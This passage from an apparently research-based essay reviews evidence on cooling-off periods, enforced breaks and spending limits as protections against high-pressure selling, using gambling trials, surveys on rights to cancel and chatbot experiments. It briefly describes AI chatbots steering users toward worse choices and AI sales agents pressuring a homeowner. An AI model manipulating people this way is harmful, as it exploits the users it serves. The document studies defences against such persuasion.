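A much larger experiment suggests that buyers often foresee their own inertia. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) offered subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically to over a million readers of a European newspaper. Many readers did show inertia, but most anticipated it when deciding whether to subscribe. Automatic renewal cut take-up of the offer by 35%, and total subscribers over 20 months by 23%.

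This gives some reassurance to firms that fear opt-ins, since people may be readier to try something that lapses if they do nothing. It is less reassuring about high-pressure selling, because the newspaper's readers were considering an ordinary subscription, whereas a homeowner who expects her roof to fail this winter is unlikely to consider that she might fail to cancel.

### A day to reconsider an unfair offer

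The Australian participants had no strong feelings to get over, but *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a 24-hour pause on people with a reason to be angry. Its 1,250 participants, mostly students, played a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposed to split ten units of money either equally or 8:2 in their own favour. The other could accept the offer or reject it, which left both with nothing.

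The second player learned only after answering that there would be a chance to reconsider, and received an email the next day asking for a final decision. Some pairs played for cash, at one euro per unit. The others played for lottery tickets worth an average of one euro each, with six prizes of €500. The researchers used the lottery because they wanted to imitate high stakes without paying for them.

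Rejections fell from 27.7% to 20.5% after the pause among the 112 people offered two lottery tickets out of ten, but only from 42.6% to 39.4% among the 94 offered two euros in cash. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high.

The individual decisions make this less certain. In the lottery version, 11 people switched from rejecting to accepting and three switched the other way. In the cash version, nine switched to accepting and six to rejecting. Similar shares of people changed their minds in the two versions (12.5% for lottery tickets and 16% for cash), but the changes nearly cancelled out for cash. The fall in rejections in the lottery version was statistically significant on the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.029), but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test (p = 0.057). The falls in the two versions did not differ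 significantly.

After the pause, 29 people changed their answers, but 86% of those who received an unfair offer gave the same answer twice. The experiment had no group that reconsidered immediately, so some of the switching may have come from the second chance rather than the day's wait. At the final decision, people with unfair offers still recalled feeling more anger than people with equal offers, so the anger had not simply gone. Nine of the 11 people who switched to accepting lottery tickets said that two tickets were better than none, which suggests that they were giving more weight to the prize.

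About 93% of the people with unfair offers returned to make a final decision, although the stakes were hardly higher than in Australia, so small stakes can't fully explain why Harrison and Newton's participants did so little. Oechssler and colleagues told people straight after their first answer that they would have a chance to change it before the experiment ended, and emailed each of them the next day to ask for a final decision. An ordinary right to cancel relies on unhappy buyers to come forward. If the law instead required the homeowner to answer yes or no on the third day, she would be much more likely to reconsider, though she might well give the same answer.

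Being angry at an unfair offer also differs from believing a persuasive sales pitch. A night's sleep may reduce the homeowner's alarm, but it gives her no new information about her roof.

In Grossmann's experiment with the boxes, rule-makers predicted that players with a day to think would take less risk and choose slightly closer to what the rule-makers considered best. But they capped these players just as tightly as those who had to decide at once. Only four people actually played the game, so the experiment is evidence of what people expect from a wait, not of its effects.

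### Making people write before they continue

An AI interface can also interrupt a conversation before the persuader has finished. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested an animated dog that barked when a classifier detected a manipulative message. The version with a dismissible alert made people less likely to choose what the chatbot steered them toward. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its rival. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the alert.

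Another group saw the same kind of alert but had to type a reply before the conversation could continue. The researchers had predicted that this forced reflection would protect people best. Participants in this group followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, not significantly different from the control group (71.7%) or the group with the dismissible alert (53.7%). With 30 people in each group, the forced reply could have reduced compliance by anything from nothing to about 18 percentage points. The experiment gives no reason to think that requiring a reply works better than a simple alert, but it doesn't show that requiring one has no effect.

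Frequent interruptions may have been part of the problem. The classifier's error rates imply that the dog barked at about 13 of the chatbot's 28 messages, including about four that were meant to be harmless. The software accepted any text, so people who had to write 13 replies may have started typing anything that would let them continue. A single compulsory question before a large payment would be less tiresome and might work better.

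Earlier research on techniques that force people to think also has mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice in one-off decisions if they have to commit to their own answer first. They also cite a study with 373 participants in which three such techniques did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence.

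### Waiting for the AI or working before it helps

Slowing down the AI's replies interrupts people less, but people may not use the time to think. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that started each reply after two, nine or 20 seconds. The length of the delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers.

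The longer waits did make the answers seem more thoughtful. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.8 after two-second waits and 6.1 after longer ones, although the same model wrote all the replies. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five described using the time productively, for example by planning their next question. If this applies to selling, a rule that only slowed the roofing agent could make its advice seem more considered. The limit that weakened AI persuaders used much longer waits, but it also shortened their messages.

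Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles to using a chatbot on 24 people doing short writing tasks. In one version, people had to write at least 20 words before the chatbot would answer, and in another they had to draft their own answer first. A third hid the reply unless people held down four keys, and a fourth showed it for only 15 seconds at a time. The fifth limited the chatbot to a single sentence, and the sixth limited it to asking questions. All six made the tasks longer and harder than with an ordinary chatbot. Their effects on how much people remembered were less consistent.

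All six also made people feel the finished text was more their own. This is welcome in an essay but could be a disadvantage in a sales conversation. People tend to stand by what they have written, so a homeowner who has to write out why she needs a new roof may talk herself into it. It would be safer to ask her for something the agent has not supplied, such as what another roofer quoted.

Chen and Gero rejected long lockouts because such delays seemed out of proportion to a quick exchange and risked feeling like a punishment. They wanted people to keep using the chatbot, but more thoughtfully. There may be good reason for a consumer law to end the conversation, so a design that is too annoying for a writing assistant could still suit an expensive sale.

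*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between making people wait for AI help and making them do some of the work first. In the experiment, 398 people wrote about the four-day working week. One group had a normal chatbot throughout. A second group had a chatbot that only coached them until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument, after which it would also write text for them. For the third group, the chatbot unlocked at the same times as it had for members of the second group, regardless of how much people had done themselves. A fourth group wrote without AI.

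Afterwards, everyone looked for mistakes in AI-written passages without help. The people who had earned access through their own work finished faster than those who had only waited. They identified errors about as accurately and were better at classifying them. They also sent more prompts while writing. The total time spent on the study did not differ significantly between groups.

This suggests that a delay is more useful when people spend it forming their own view. The evidence is limited because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and because the chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone. In a sale, the homeowner might have to record her budget and the condition of her roof before the agent could make an offer, so that she could compare the pitch with her own record. No experiment described here has tested this, or put any wait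 between an AI's sales pitch and a purchase.

### Timed reminders in companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, requires a milder interruption for AI systems that people use for company and emotional support. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

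Adults in California get no timed reminder. The operator has to tell them they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, which would probably exempt the roofing company's agent. New York's law on AI companions, as enacted in 2025, covers users of all ages, but the notice it requires every three hours only has to tell them they are not communicating with a human.

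These reminders will probably do little to protect people from persuasion. The first notice comes after three hours, almost 13 times the length of the median conversation in the experiments with AI persuaders, so a chatbot could change someone's mind long before it appears. Telling people that an AI wrote a political message did not make the message significantly less persuasive. The watchdog's alerts did change choices, but they appeared beside the suspect message, just before people had to decide. A timed notice will rarely appear just before a decision.

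The notice also suggests a break without pausing the conversation, so it is much weaker than an actual break. A teenager who reads it can keep typing immediately, and the law doesn't stop the chatbot from encouraging her to stay. But SB 243 is mainly about self-harm, sexual content and children's safety, and a reminder may help a young user who has lost track of time.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required reminders for all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Those steps would have restricted the chatbots without requiring users to notice anything. The final law contains neither requirement.

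A real break would stop the chatbot from replying for a set time, like the enforced breaks used in gambling, and from sending unprompted messages. The law would need an exception for people in crisis, so that they are not cut off while asking for help. It would also have to prevent users from moving to another chatbot, which a rule applied separately to each operator could not do.

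## Gambling safeguards tested on live sites

Some gambling sites already lock customers out for set periods, so researchers can use their records to study the effects of a break. Gambling is a demanding test of structural protection because operators earn more when people keep playing, and a safeguard has to work while the customer still wants to continue. Customers bet their own money and operators log every bet, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do.

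A safeguard that works on a gambling site may not work against AI persuasion because, unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can ask a person why she is hesitating, answer her objection or tell her that the break is a formality. Safeguards that fail with gamblers may still work for other people, because some gamblers have an addiction that few roof buyers share.

### A break after an hour's play

Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian government's gambling operator, made anyone who had gambled for an hour stop for 90 seconds. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019) studied this break among 7,190 players on its video lottery terminals in *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling*. They found no significant effect on how much players staked in their next session or how long that session lasted. But everyone who played for an hour got the break, so the researchers could only compare interrupted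 sessions with similar ones that had ended on their own.

A randomised experiment on the operator's website followed in April and May 2020. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) report in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* that 21,129 players had 156,989 breaks between them. About 60% kept the usual 90-second break. The rest received a break with a logout button, randomly set to last 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Players could not avoid the break by opening the site on another device.

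| Enforced break | Median extra time away after it ended | Extra time away after the longest quarter of breaks | Median change in amount bet, hour after against hour before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes or more | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes or more | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes or more | −17% |

The 15-minute break kept players away for longer than the lockout itself. The median total was about 21 minutes, compared with two minutes for the shortest break. Some players may have used the time to reconsider, and others may have started doing something else and returned late.

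Once people resumed, they bet about as much as players who had waited only 90 seconds. Betting fell by nearly a fifth in every group, but the breaks probably did not cause this. An hour of continuous play is often an unusually heavy session, and a more ordinary one tends to follow.

This measure of spending starts only when play resumes, so it leaves out bets that people would have placed during the break. Someone who gambles for a fixed evening would spend about a quarter less of it playing with 15-minute breaks than with 90-second ones, but someone who plays until she has lost a set amount would lose just as much with either. Playing to a set loss may be common among Norsk Tipping's heaviest customers, who usually reach its compulsory monthly loss limit early in the month. The number of breaks jumped on 1 May, when those limits reset.

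The experiment compared different breaks but had no group that could play without a break, so it cannot show how a 90-second break compares with none.

Some players also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. Adding this recognition-based protection to a structural one made no significant difference to how long they stayed away after a break of any length. But hiding the countdown clock lengthened the time away after a 90-second break by about two-thirds, presumably because players did not know when they could start again.

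### Effects that end with the rule

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) is a second analysis of the same experiment and covers 23,234 players. It adds data from the weeks before and after the experiment, and focuses on 12,510 players who had at least one break before the experiment and one during it.

Hopfgartner and colleagues divided these players by how quickly they had usually resumed play before the experiment. The hurried half had typically waited about ten seconds and the unhurried half 84 seconds. With 15-minute breaks, the hurried players' extra time away rose by 1,863% and the unhurried players' by 966%. The researchers conclude that longer breaks work better on hurried players, but in minutes the effect was larger for unhurried players. Applying the percentages to those typical waits gives about three minutes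 of extra time away for hurried players and about 15 for unhurried players, so the hurried players still returned sooner.

Players who logged out during a break stayed away longest, and more players logged out when the break was longer. But people who have decided to stop are the most likely to log out, so this doesn't show that logging out kept them away. The randomised comparison between the 90-second breaks with and without the button is a fairer test. The button lengthened the time away by 24%, which is only a few seconds.

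After the experiment, everyone went back to 90-second breaks and most of the effect disappeared. Only players who had received more than nine of the 15-minute breaks kept a significant part of it, waiting 60% to 66% longer than before. For someone who used to wait ten seconds, that is six or seven seconds more. Players had not learned to take breaks by themselves, so such a rule has to stay in force to be useful.

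About 97% of players in every group were still customers afterwards. This is some evidence against displacement, because players annoyed by a 15-minute wait did not leave for good. They may still have spent the 15 minutes on another site.

### An hour's break after ten deposits

The largest effects come from a longer break triggered by repeated deposits. On about 20 August 2021, the online casino operator Skillonnet began locking British customers out for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after. Among customers who made ten deposits, the share making an eleventh that day fell from 73% to 32%, and the share betting again fell from 99.9% to 55%.

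The study was not randomised, although customers in the two periods were similar in age, sex and earlier losses. A more serious problem is that it measured outcomes only until midnight. A customer who made her tenth deposit at 11:30 pm could not play again that day, so part of the effect is automatic. The lockout also began as soon as she made the deposit, before she could bet the money, whereas nearly all customers who were not locked out went on to bet what they had just deposited.

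The benefit had gone by the next day. The share of customers making a deposit was nearly the same in both periods (58% and 59%), and the share placing a bet was slightly higher with the break (71%) than without it (66%). Some customers may have been betting money that the lockout had left in their accounts. Three weeks later, deposits, bets and time spent playing did not differ significantly.

It is unclear whether the break drove customers away. The results section reports that 48.9% of customers with the break were still betting weeks later, compared with 41.2% of those without it, but the discussion reverses these figures and concludes that loyalty fell.

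An hour's break can end a bad evening of gambling without changing whether the customer wants to gamble the next day. A break that short would help a homeowner considering a roof contract mainly when the seller needs it signed that night.

### Craving during a break

The usual argument for breaks is that gamblers can slip into a trance-like state in which they lose track of time and money, and that an interruption brings them out of it. Harris and Griffiths (2017), in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, point to a contrary theory that stopping someone partway through a driven behaviour may make things worse because she cannot complete it.

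A laboratory experiment by Blaszczynski and colleagues supports the theory. They had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then gave them either no break or a break of three or eight minutes. Craving was lowest with no break and highest after eight minutes. If persuasion works similarly, a short wait could leave the homeowner keener to sign than before.

But the students were not playing for real money, and 15 minutes may be too short to produce the state that breaks are meant to interrupt. Hopfgartner and colleagues looked for signs of craving among real gamblers and found none. Players did not hurry back after longer breaks or bet more when they returned. The researchers did not ask players about craving, though, so they might have felt more of it without acting on it.

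Much longer breaks from gambling may reduce craving. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024), a review of 55 studies, describes a randomised trial in which at-risk online gamblers could not lift a seven-day exclusion. Their cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling decreased, but their gambling habits soon afterwards did not change. The review calls the evidence on forced breaks mixed and inconclusive, and suggests that a break of an hour may work better than one of a minute or so.

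Slowing the game is an alternative to stopping it. Riley and colleagues found only one study of this, in which 1,002 experienced gamblers played online roulette at normal or reduced speed. Those who played the slower game bet less money, even though they played for longer. Similarly, capping the speed and message length of AI persuaders made them less persuasive, but they remained effective.

### Prompts to set a limit

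A deposit limit commits a customer to paying no more than a set amount into an account. Few people set one without a prompt. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested a prompt to set a limit on 4,328 new customers in Finland who mainly played online slots. The operator, Paf, randomly assigned them to see the prompt during registration, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all.

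Customers were much more likely to set a limit when prompted. When the prompt appeared during registration, 45% set one, compared with 39% when it appeared before the first deposit, 22% when it appeared after it, and 6.5% of those who saw no prompt. The lower uptake after the first deposit fits the idea that people find it easier to bind themselves before the temptation begins.

Losses hardly differed between prompted and unprompted customers. Over 90 days, 79% of each group lost money. Among those who did, prompted customers lost about 8% less, but the margin of error ran from 20% less to 7% more. The most active tenth of customers showed no sign of a benefit either.

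The trial is better evidence about prompts than about limits. The prompts led only 29 more customers in every 100 to set a limit. Even if each of them had lost a fifth less as a result, the average loss would have fallen by about 6%, too little for the trial to detect reliably. Ivanova and colleagues say that testing whether limits work would require randomly assigning people limits of a certain size.

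Simply comparing customers who set limits with those who don't would be misleading. Among customers who saw no prompt to set a limit, those who set one anyway lost more than the others, probably because heavy gamblers were looking for help. Among customers who saw a prompt during registration or before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less, but they may have been cautious to begin with.

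### Reasons and reminders

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tried to make limits more effective by adding a psychological commitment. Its *Safer gambling tools* (2021) reports a trial that invited 23,592 customers of the betting company bet365 who had no deposit limit to set one. A third were assigned the ordinary form, a third a form that also asked what advice they would give someone else setting a limit, and a third a form that let them choose a reason for their own limit, such as sticking to a budget. Customers who gave advice or a reason were later sent it in text messages.

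Both additions to the form reduced the share of customers who set a limit, from 4.4% with the ordinary form to 3.6% among those asked for advice and 2.9% among those asked for a reason. The extra reading and choices may have put people off, or they may have disliked thinking about why they needed a limit. Deposits over the next 30 days were almost the same in all three groups, at an estimated £265 to £273 per customer. So few people set limits that even a large effect on their deposits would barely have changed these averages.

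The limits were high. With the ordinary form, the median limit was equivalent to about £1,000 a month. Across the whole trial, customers who set limits had deposited an average of £983 in the month before. Most of them had probably deposited much less, because a few heavy gamblers pull up the average, so many of the limits would have let people deposit as much as before.

In an earlier trial by the same team, bet365 removed the highest amounts from the menu, and customers set limits about half as large. They also deposited an estimated 4% to 18% less, although the difference was not statistically significant. Changing what people can easily choose seems more promising than asking them to reflect on their choice.

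### Bettors who expect to break even

To help customers control their betting, American sportsbooks favour summaries of past results and voluntary limits. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, tested both on frequent sports bettors who had linked their betting accounts to the study. The 444 people in the main analysis expected on average to break even over the next month, but the average participant lost 7.5 cents for every dollar wagered.

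The researchers showed a random half of the participants how much they had won or lost so far that year. These participants became slightly more hopeful after good news and less hopeful after bad, but on average they remained as overoptimistic as before. They wrongly expected their future results to be better than their past ones, which they had not been overestimating.

Separately, a random half of participants had to enter a weekly betting limit in each of their apps, though they could enter $9,999,999 if they did not want one. The limits they chose implied only 3% less betting than they had predicted. Brown and colleagues estimate that removing all self-control problems would have cut betting by about 8%, so the limits addressed less than half of the problem. The 3% compares people's limits with their predictions, so it does not show that they bet less.

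Limits had the advantage of placing little burden on people without self-control problems, who almost never set restrictive ones. Many people who said they wanted to bet less did not set restrictive limits either, apparently because they did not know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks. Before the study, 93% of participants had heard of limit tools and 7% had used one.

The larger problem was that participants were wrong about the returns even when calm. A commitment rule does not help if a person holds the same false belief when calm as when excited. Someone who expects to break even has little reason to limit her betting. Similarly, once an AI has convinced the homeowner that her roof will fail this winter, she has no reason to lower her payment limit and may have reason to raise it.

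### Why a chosen limit may not bind

A limit reduces a customer's spending only if it is lower than what she would otherwise have spent, she leaves it in place, and she does not gamble the money elsewhere. Someone who usually deposits £300 a month gains nothing from a £1,000 monthly limit, however firmly the operator enforces it.

Paf's customers could lower a limit immediately but had to wait seven days to raise or remove one, the kind of asymmetry that self-binding theory recommends. Even so, between 29% and 41% of the customers in each group who set a limit raised or removed it within the 90 days. Customers who tried to deposit more than their limit saw a refusal message with a link for changing the limit. A regular gambler will probably still want to play after waiting seven days.

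Many of these limits stopped deposits. About half of the people who set a limit during registration or before their first deposit reached it at least once. Some of them may then have gambled on another site, which Paf's records would not include.

Gamblers can also make stricter commitments. Customers of the British bank Monzo can block gambling payments, and to lift the block they must speak to staff and then wait 48 hours. The free service Gamstop shuts people out of every online gambling operator licensed in Britain for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. These tools are harder to get round, but few people use them. The Behavioural Insights Team cites self-exclusion rates ranging from 0.1% to 6% of customers.

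A generous limit is more useful against a single large purchase than against gambling losses. Those losses usually build up through many deposits that each look normal, so only a fairly tight limit will catch them. An $18,000 roof would exceed almost any limit a household might set on its everyday payments. The gambling trials therefore give good reason to doubt that the homeowner would have set a bank limit, but little reason to think the payment would have got past it.

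### What operators allowed researchers to test

Operators influenced what most of these studies could find. The Behavioural Insights Team wanted a stronger commitment, in which a friend or colleague chosen by the customer would get a message if the customer broke a limit. bet365 said this was not technically feasible. For similar reasons, it ruled out including new customers, about half of whom set limits voluntarily, and linking directly to the limit tool in the invitation email. The trial therefore tested a weaker commitment, mostly on people who had already declined to set a limit.

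Because Norsk Tipping was concerned about customer satisfaction, most players kept the usual break and the test of a hidden countdown was limited to 90 seconds. The data from its experiment are commercially sensitive and not public. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position and had a confidentiality agreement with the university. The published paper gives losses on an adjusted scale instead of in euros. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the trial with Paf's customers found no benefit from a tool that operators like to advertise. But outsiders can't easily check the figures, and operators have little reason to offer their most effective safeguards for testing. Riley and colleagues question whether companies that profit from gambling are suited to running harm-reduction policies.

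Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by asking bettors for their data directly, so they did not need the sportsbooks' agreement. Researchers could study AI sellers the same way if customers agreed to share their conversations and purchases, but the sample would be unusual. Of 12,912 people who clicked on the sports-betting study's advertisements, only 555 linked all their accounts, and participants in the final analysis were 96% male and far better educated than most weekly sports bettors.

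## Rights to cancel: surveys and seller records

Researchers who study rights to cancel have mostly had to ask sellers how often customers change their minds, or customers what they remember, whereas those who study enforced breaks in gambling can count every bet a gambler places afterwards. The sellers' and customers' answers suggest that people rarely cancel most kinds of purchase, but they don't show how many people wanted to cancel.

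### An answer to the salesman at the door

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the American right to cancel to Britain. In 1962 the Molony committee on consumer protection considered such a right for hire purchase, in which the buyer pays in instalments. The committee found letting one side out of a bargain "novel and not inherently attractive", but thought trusting buyers needed protection from unscrupulous sellers. Parliament adopted the right in the Hire Purchase Act 1964. Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and other states followed. In 1968 Congress gave people three days to cancel many credit agreements secured on their homes, including many home-improvement contracts. In 1972 the FTC issued its three-day rule for doorstep sales, which took effect in 1974. The EU's 14-day cancellation period comes from a 2011 directive.

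Witnesses at the FTC's 1971 hearings explained that selling at the door was a special problem because a householder can't walk out of her own living room, may feel she owes a visitor courtesy, and has no other prices to compare. Salesmen often pretended they weren't selling anything. One encyclopedia company's script began "I'm not a salesman so please don't be alarmed" and offered the family a free set of books. The family only had to pay nine cents a day for ten years of updates, about $330 in total. The script then steered them towards paying it all within two years.

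Senator Frank Moss told the hearings that a right to cancel would make such pressure pointless. If a purchase still has to make sense after the customer has thought about it, a salesman gains nothing by rushing the signature. On this argument, the right protects even people who never use it, because sellers stop pressuring them. But sellers have a reason to stop only if enough pressured buyers cancel, and if 2% do, the seller keeps 98% of the sales made through pressure.

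### How many buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a right to cancel. Only 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions, of which 175 were home-improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. Of the 200, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right.

Sovern also reviews three earlier American surveys. A *Yale Law Journal* study asked dealers in Connecticut about a one-day right to cancel, and the FTC commissioned separate surveys of consumers and company executives. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports a survey of the Australian state's residents and long interviews with 22 traders and 32 consumers.

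| Survey | Who answered | Cancellations they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, published 1969 | About 44 dealers | Seven dealers had customers who used the right |
| FTC consumer survey, 1981 | More than 1,400 consumers | None had used the right |
| FTC executive survey, 1981 | 100 executives of direct-selling companies | 0.3% of contracts |
| Consumer Affairs Victoria, 2008 | 1,500 consumers | 8% had cancelled a contract in the past two years |
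| Sovern, 2010 | 155 sellers | 35% of sellers said "never", and 29% said under 1% of buyers |

The sellers' figures are rough. In the 1981 survey, 35% of the executives either did not know whether customers had cancelled or said that distributors handled cancellations. An answer of "never" in 2010 also depends on how many contracts a firm had signed. If 1% of customers cancel, a contractor with 50 past customers has a 60% chance of never having seen a cancellation. Sellers who use hard tactics may also have been the least willing to talk. None of the 40 debt-management companies the researchers called answered any questions.

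The Victorian figure understates how often buyers cancel, because most residents had not recently bought anything that the right covered. About 43% had bought or cancelled such a contract in the past two years, so nearly one in five of them had cancelled at least once. At first 19% of residents said they had used a right to cancel, but the researchers counted only those whose purchase and timing fitted the law.

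Gas and electricity contracts accounted for 59% of the Victorian cancellations. A household that cancels a new energy contract usually still has its old supplier, which has a strong incentive to keep it as a customer. One woman, for example, rang her existing supplier a few days after signing with a doorstep salesman, got a better offer and cancelled. A homeowner who signs with a roofer has no existing supplier to make a counter-offer.

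Most people who cancelled in Victoria had learned something new. Asked for their reason, 53% said the deal had no benefit or was worse than another one, and 35% said the seller had misled them or described the product badly. Only 12% mentioned pressure from the salesperson. These answers fit the idea that a wait helps more when people use it to check the seller's claims, though people may not like to admit being pressured.

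### Written and spoken notice

In Sovern's survey, 51 sellers gave customers written notice of their right to cancel but never mentioned it aloud, while 106 said they mentioned it at least sometimes. Among sellers who never mentioned the right, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who did mention it. At least 1% of customers cancelled, according to 20% of the sellers who never mentioned the right and 43% of those who did.

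Sovern concludes that the law should require sellers to explain the right to cancel aloud, as some American states already do. People often sign contracts without reading them, and hearing about the right from the seller may make cancelling seem more acceptable. Some sellers evidently expected a spoken explanation to have an effect, including one who avoided the subject because mentioning it might "induce a cancellation".

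But the sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the comparison doesn't show that mentioning it caused the difference. Firms with many customers may be more likely to have a standard script that covers the right, and they are also more likely to have seen at least one cancellation. Some sellers may also have mentioned the right in order to win over hesitant customers, who would have been more likely to cancel anyway. A trial that randomly assigned salespeople to mention the right or stay silent about it would settle the matter if it also counted how many customers signed.

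If the whole difference is real, speaking to customers about the right to cancel may double cancellations. Even so, most sellers who did this reported that fewer than 1% of their customers cancelled.

### Why so few people cancel

A low cancellation rate could mean that buyers are happy, that they don't know about the right, that they know but do nothing, or that sellers have stopped pressing people. Seller records can't distinguish between these explanations, because a seller sees only the customers who come forward. The rate is the product of four things:

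cancellation rate = p × r × k × a

Here p is the share of buyers who signed only because of the pitch, r is the share of those buyers who regret it before the deadline, k is the share of regretful buyers who know about the right to cancel, and a is the share of that last group who use it. These invented figures show that two very different markets can give the same answer.

| Out of 100 buyers | Contented market | Pressured market |
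|---|---|---|
| Signed only because of the pitch | 2 | 50 |
| Regret it before the deadline | 1 | 20 |
| Regret it and know about the right | 1 | 10 |
| Cancel | 1 | 1 |

The right to cancel helps everyone who needs it in the contented market, but only one in 20 of those who need it in the pressured market. Contractors in both markets would truthfully tell a researcher that 1% of their customers cancel.

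Surveys of buyers help to separate the explanations. The 1981 consumer survey supports the explanation that buyers were content, since 78% said they were very satisfied. Only 28 were dissatisfied, and only seven of those had been unhappy before the goods arrived. The goods usually arrived after the three days for cancelling had passed. Most buyers also knew about the right to cancel, since about 80% said someone had told them about it before they agreed to buy. When asked why they had done nothing, 63% of dissatisfied buyers said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% thought acting would do no good and 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson.

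People may also have had time to withdraw before signing. Retirement villages in Victoria must give people the documents at least 21 days before they sign the contract, and no operator in the study could remember a cancellation in the three days after signing. Large building firms said that 20% to 25% of customers pulled out during the 12 to 15 weeks of quotations, soil tests and drawings before the contract. Many of Sovern's contractors probably dealt with customers who had invited them and compared quotations, unlike the homeowner who signed after forty minutes.

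Unsolicited sales in Victoria look more like the pressured market. About a quarter of all buyers had second thoughts, but the share was 49% for telephone purchases and 37% for door-to-door purchases, compared with 15% for used cars. A third of buyers did not know when they bought that they could cancel.

Among people in Victoria who had second thoughts about a purchase but didn't cancel, 23% said the cancellation period had already ended. Another 16% hadn't thought of cancelling, 9% said it seemed too hard, 5% felt intimidated and only 3% said they hadn't known about the right. Many had become unhappy only after using the product, when it would have been too late to cancel even if the right were well known and easy to use.

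Some people who regretted a purchase in time to cancel it did not do so, even though they knew they had the right. One couple spent days arguing about whether to cancel an education programme that had cost them just over $6,000. The wife wanted to, but she was embarrassed and expected the salesman to demand a reason. She also read in the contract that the company could seek payment for services already supplied, and worried that her reason would not be good enough. They kept the programme. Fear of the seller and a frightening contract were enough to stop this couple from cancelling, though attachment to a purchase and the wish to be consistent may also deter people.

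A longer period would help some people. Consumers in Victoria had ten days to cancel purchases made at the door or by telephone. Almost half of those who cancelled did so within three days. Many of the others might have missed the three-day American deadline, although a shorter deadline might also have led them to cancel sooner. American lawmakers had little evidence for choosing three days, and Sovern thinks they went largely by "feel".

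The evidence that the right to cancel deters high-pressure selling is weak. Officials and consumer groups told the FTC that complaints had fallen sharply after their states adopted such laws. But Michigan's consumer council had received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, and the customer had asked to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the rule might have cleaned up the market, but that the market might equally have had few problems to begin with.

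Sovern doubts that unscrupulous sellers would fear cancellations when they are so rare. Cancellations could be rare because the threat of them deters sellers from using pressure, but a seller can easily test that threat by pressing customers harder and seeing how many cancel. High-pressure selling had not disappeared by 2010. Without being asked, 14 of the 200 businesses said that other sellers used high-pressure tactics or that customers had complained of such tactics.

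### "You can always cancel"

Sellers can make the right to cancel part of their pitch. One witness at the 1971 hearings had bought magazines from a salesman who assured him he could cancel at any time. When he tried, the company refused, and its office turned out not to exist. Jerome Shuman, a law professor, predicted that salesmen would use a legal right to cancel in the same way, telling customers they were safer buying at the door than in a shop.

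Some traders in Victoria used the right to cancel to encourage customers to sign up. An introduction agency, which finds partners for single people, said that offering three days to reconsider "definitely helps them commit". But a telecommunications company found that 20% of customers cancelled when its sales teams used the right as a "carrot". The rate fell to 5% after the company told the teams to stop.

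The company's figures show why a high cancellation rate does not necessarily mean good protection. Suppose that 100 people signed when salespeople offered the reassurance, and 80 kept the contract. If the same 80 would have bought without it, the 5% cancellation rate without the reassurance implies about 84 signatures. The reassurance would then have produced about 16 extra contracts that were all cancelled, leaving everyone somewhat worse off. Because the company reported only the rates, its figures cannot rule out that the reassurance also won customers who stayed.

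Sellers gain most from reassuring buyers that they can cancel when buyers expect to do so and then don't. Sovern cites research finding that buyers overestimate how likely they are to cancel, because they wrongly expect to have more time later. If 20 hesitant people sign because they can cancel, and only two cancel, the seller gains 18 sales from a rule meant to prevent such sales. Hoeppner therefore predicts, in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, that a right to cancel will lead too many people to sign and too few to withdraw.

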